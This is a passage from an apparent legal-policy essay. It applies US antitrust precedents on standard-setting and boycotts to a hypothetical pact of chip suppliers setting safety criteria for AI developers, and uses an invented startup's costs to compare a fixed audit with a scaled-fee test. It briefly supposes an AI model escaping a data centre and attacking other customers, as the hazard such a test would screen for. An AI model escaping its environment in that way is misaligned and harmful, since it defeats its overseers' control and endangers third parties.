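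The Court decided only on immunity and left the rules of liability for standard-setting to other cases. But it explained that private safety standards are likely to help competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and when procedures prevent bias from members who would gain from excluding a product. Those who write criteria for compute should therefore have no stake in any developer, which would rule out the five signatories and, because of their investments, X, Y and Z. These companies could still submit evidence that S's methods are dangerous, as long as somebody else decided. Brennan likewise said that Allied was free to present accurate scientific evidence to a neutral body and to argue for it vigorously.

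The result also shows that sincere concern about safety gives little legal protection. The steel companies may have been partly right about fumes. The 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of fewer than three storeys, and the 1987 edition allowed it in buildings of any height. If the companies had left the decision to the experts, any resulting restriction would have been far easier to defend.

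### A checklist for compute

Admission criteria for a compute pact would probably need to meet eight conditions. Courts have required other organisations to meet some of them, and the rest are inferences about what would persuade a judge.

| Criteria should be | Case or inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a stated hazard | Partly from a case | Goldberg required a need of the organisation; stating the hazard in writing is inference |
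| Measurable | Case | Goldberg on credit and reputation |
| No wider than needed | Case | Goldberg on office hours |
| Equally applied to members | Case | The St. Louis and AP orders, though Moore did not require it of Visa |
| Free of any competitor's veto | Case | The AP order, and the U.S. Supreme Court on biased standard-setting |
| Affordable for small developers | Mostly inference | Goldberg tied fees to costs, but costs can be high |
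| Open to equivalent safeguards | Inference | An extension of the rule against excessive breadth |
| Backed by reasons and an independent appeal | Inference | Antitrust law does not itself require a hearing |

The affordability condition goes furthest beyond what the cases require. If an audit really costs $20 million, charging $20 million for it is consistent with what Goldberg said about fees. In a 1989 decision summarised in LexPlug's *James William Pope v. Mississippi Real Estate Commission*, the Fifth Circuit upheld a real estate board's dues that depended on the number of agents in each agency. A certifying body could use that decision to defend fees that rise with a developer's size, but the decision does not oblige anyone to charge small developers less.

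Accepting equivalent safeguards follows fairly naturally from the treatment of part-time brokers, who could be available to clients without keeping an office open all day. *Radiant Burners*, in which a committee allegedly misjudged an unfamiliar ceramic burner, is another reason to allow for unusual designs. But someone has to decide what counts as equivalent, which brings back some of the discretion that made the reputation rule fail. Courts have tolerated such discretion where nothing more objective was available, such as in judging whether someone plays golf well enough for a professional tour. The body could reduce the problem by specifying a result and leaving the method open. For instance, it might require that an AI model fail to escape from a standard test environment in 1,000 attempts.

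The stationers' case did not require reasons or an appeal, but both are worth having. A written explanation is evidence that the body applied its criteria rather than acting on a dislike of S. The appeal should cover whether the decision was correct. Indian Head's appeal was of little use because the association's board considered only whether anyone had broken the rules.

A body that follows the checklist could still act quickly. Goldberg suggested that the brokers might lawfully keep out an applicant while the state was considering charges against it, provided the bar ended if the state cleared the applicant. The certifying body might similarly suspend a developer after a serious accident until an investigation ends.

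### Two rule sets for startup S

Suppose S has an annual budget of $100 million and each of the five signatories has $10 billion. The following two rule sets and their costs are invented.

Under the first, every developer must buy the same audit from the same auditor at a fixed price of $20 million a year. The auditor examines training records in a format that the signatories already use. S builds its models differently, and the audit term it rejects would require it to keep records in that format.

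The second rule set specifies a hazard, that a model might escape from a data centre and attack other customers, and a test for it. Developers may use any safeguard that passes. Each developer pays the certifying body 0.5% of what it spends on compute. If compute takes 60% of every developer's budget, the fee is $300,000 for S and $30 million for a signatory. Each developer also spends $3 million preparing for the test, though in reality a larger developer would probably spend more.

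| | S, with $100 million | Signatory, with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed audit | $20 million (20%) | $20 million (0.2%) |
| Scaled fee | $0.3 million (0.3%) | $30 million (0.3%) |
| Preparation for the test | $3 million (3%) | $3 million (0.03%) |
| Total under the second rule set | $3.3 million (3.3%) | $33 million (0.33%) |

The fixed audit is a minor expense for a signatory but takes a fifth of S's budget. If S paid for it entirely out of the $60 million it would otherwise spend on compute, it could buy a third less of the compute it was seeking admission to get.

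The first rule set meets some of the conditions because it is measurable and applies to everyone. A court following Goldberg might also accept the price if it reflected the auditor's costs. S would do better to attack the audit's breadth, because the audit costs the same for a small model as for a huge one, and because the record-keeping format may reflect the signatories' habits more than any danger. If a signatory owned part of the auditor or had helped to choose the format, S could add that its competitors were profiting from the rule or had written it.

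Under the second rule set, S would have less to complain about. It could keep its own methods, and the total cost would be about a sixth of the fixed audit's price. If S still refused, the suppliers could say it was rejecting any test at all. But if only the signatories' safeguards could pass the test, the freedom to choose another method would be worth nothing.

A signatory pays $13 million more under the second rule set than under the first, so the signatories have a financial reason to prefer the fixed audit, apart from any customers they would gain if S could not afford it. A signatory might object that it is subsidising a competitor, and it would have a point if testing S cost much more than the $300,000 S pays in fees. The extra cost comes from the assumed fee, and a lower fee would shrink or remove it. But a judge would still be right to ask who had proposed a fixed price, and why.

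### What openness cannot cure

All three cases about entry concerned organisations that did something besides exclude people. The brokers pooled listings, Visa's members shared a payment system, and the fire association wrote a code. A bare agreement between N and M involves no such enterprise. Goldberg quoted an earlier Fifth Circuit opinion that sorted per se unlawful boycotts into three groups. One group was boycotts meant to coerce victims into changing their trade practices, and its leading example was the dress manufacturers' boycott. A compute pact fits that description well, even if it invites S to join.

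Goldberg thought such a boycott might escape the per se rule if it was reasonably connected to a joint activity that made the market more efficient. Suppliers could say that the shared audit is that activity. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the conduit case that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than agreement on one. Good criteria make the audit easier to defend, but the suppliers would still have to explain why they needed to withhold chips. The Columbus brokers had withheld much less, since an outsider could still sell houses from its own listings and members could still share sales of their own listings with it.

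Open admission also wouldn't cure the problem with criteria that limit how fast members improve their models. Suppose the pact admitted any developer that promised not to increase its training compute by more than 50% a year. The rule would be measurable, cheap to follow and the same for everyone, but it would also be an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce. Moore described a 1984 Supreme Court decision on the NCAA, which had limited how many football games colleges could negotiate to televise. The Court accepted that college sport needs some common rules, but ruled against the television limit because it reduced output and tended to raise prices. Here, open admission would make the harm worse, because each developer that joined would leave one fewer that could outpace the rest.

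A rule that holds back a model until it passes a safety test is easier to defend. It also slows developers down, but a developer that fixes its model's problems sooner can release it sooner, so developers still have a reason to compete. This defense would be less convincing if nobody knew how to pass the test.

The same rule can also burden a small company more than a large one. Scaling the fee considerably reduced the difference between S and a signatory, but S's total cost was still ten times as large a share of its budget as the signatory's. If S has enough cash for a year, a two-month test also uses up a sixth of that time, while a large developer can keep selling its existing models. None of these cases requires a joint body to eliminate such differences, and almost any safety rule would create some. S could use them as evidence that a milder rule was available or that the signatories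 knew whom the rule would hurt, but it probably could not win merely by showing that compliance was harder for a small company.

### How openness helps the defence

The suppliers still have a good argument that a developer able to join on reasonable terms has not really lost its supply. If all five suppliers refused S outright, it could rent only 3.5% of compute. Under the second rule set, it could rent from any of them after spending 3.3% of its budget, and staying outside would be partly its own choice. The market would also be less likely to lose a competitor, so S would find it harder to show that the pact had raised the price of AI services or reduced the choice of models.

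This reply works better against the foreclosure objection than against the coercion objection, because the dress manufacturers also readmitted shops that accepted their terms, and they still lost. The second rule set at least gives the suppliers a way to distinguish their case, because S could meet those rules without giving up its cheaper or faster way of building models.

Open criteria also do not restore competition between suppliers over safety terms. If S focused on that harm, good criteria would help the suppliers mainly by supporting their justification.

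Open criteria strengthen that justification. A certificate is more useful to businesses when it covers most of the models they might buy, and cloud providers are better protected when every developer in their data centres has passed the same test. Sears made a similar argument against Visa, saying that a network becomes more efficient as it grows and so has little reason to keep anyone out. Suppliers could use that argument themselves if they admitted everyone who passed. Their claim to be excluding S for safety reasons would also be more believable if they had recently certified another developer that competed with the signatories on price.

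S could answer that if the members of a joint venture believe it will make them much more efficient, they should be willing to proceed without "a license to boycott nonmembers", as the antitrust scholar Lawrence Sullivan wrote in a treatise that Goldberg quoted. On that view, if customers value certificates as much as the suppliers say, developers will want one even without a boycott, and the suppliers can keep selling chips to those who don't. The suppliers' best answer is probably that S's customers may not pay it to prevent an attack on somebody else's data centre, so demand for certificates might not be enough to make S take the test.
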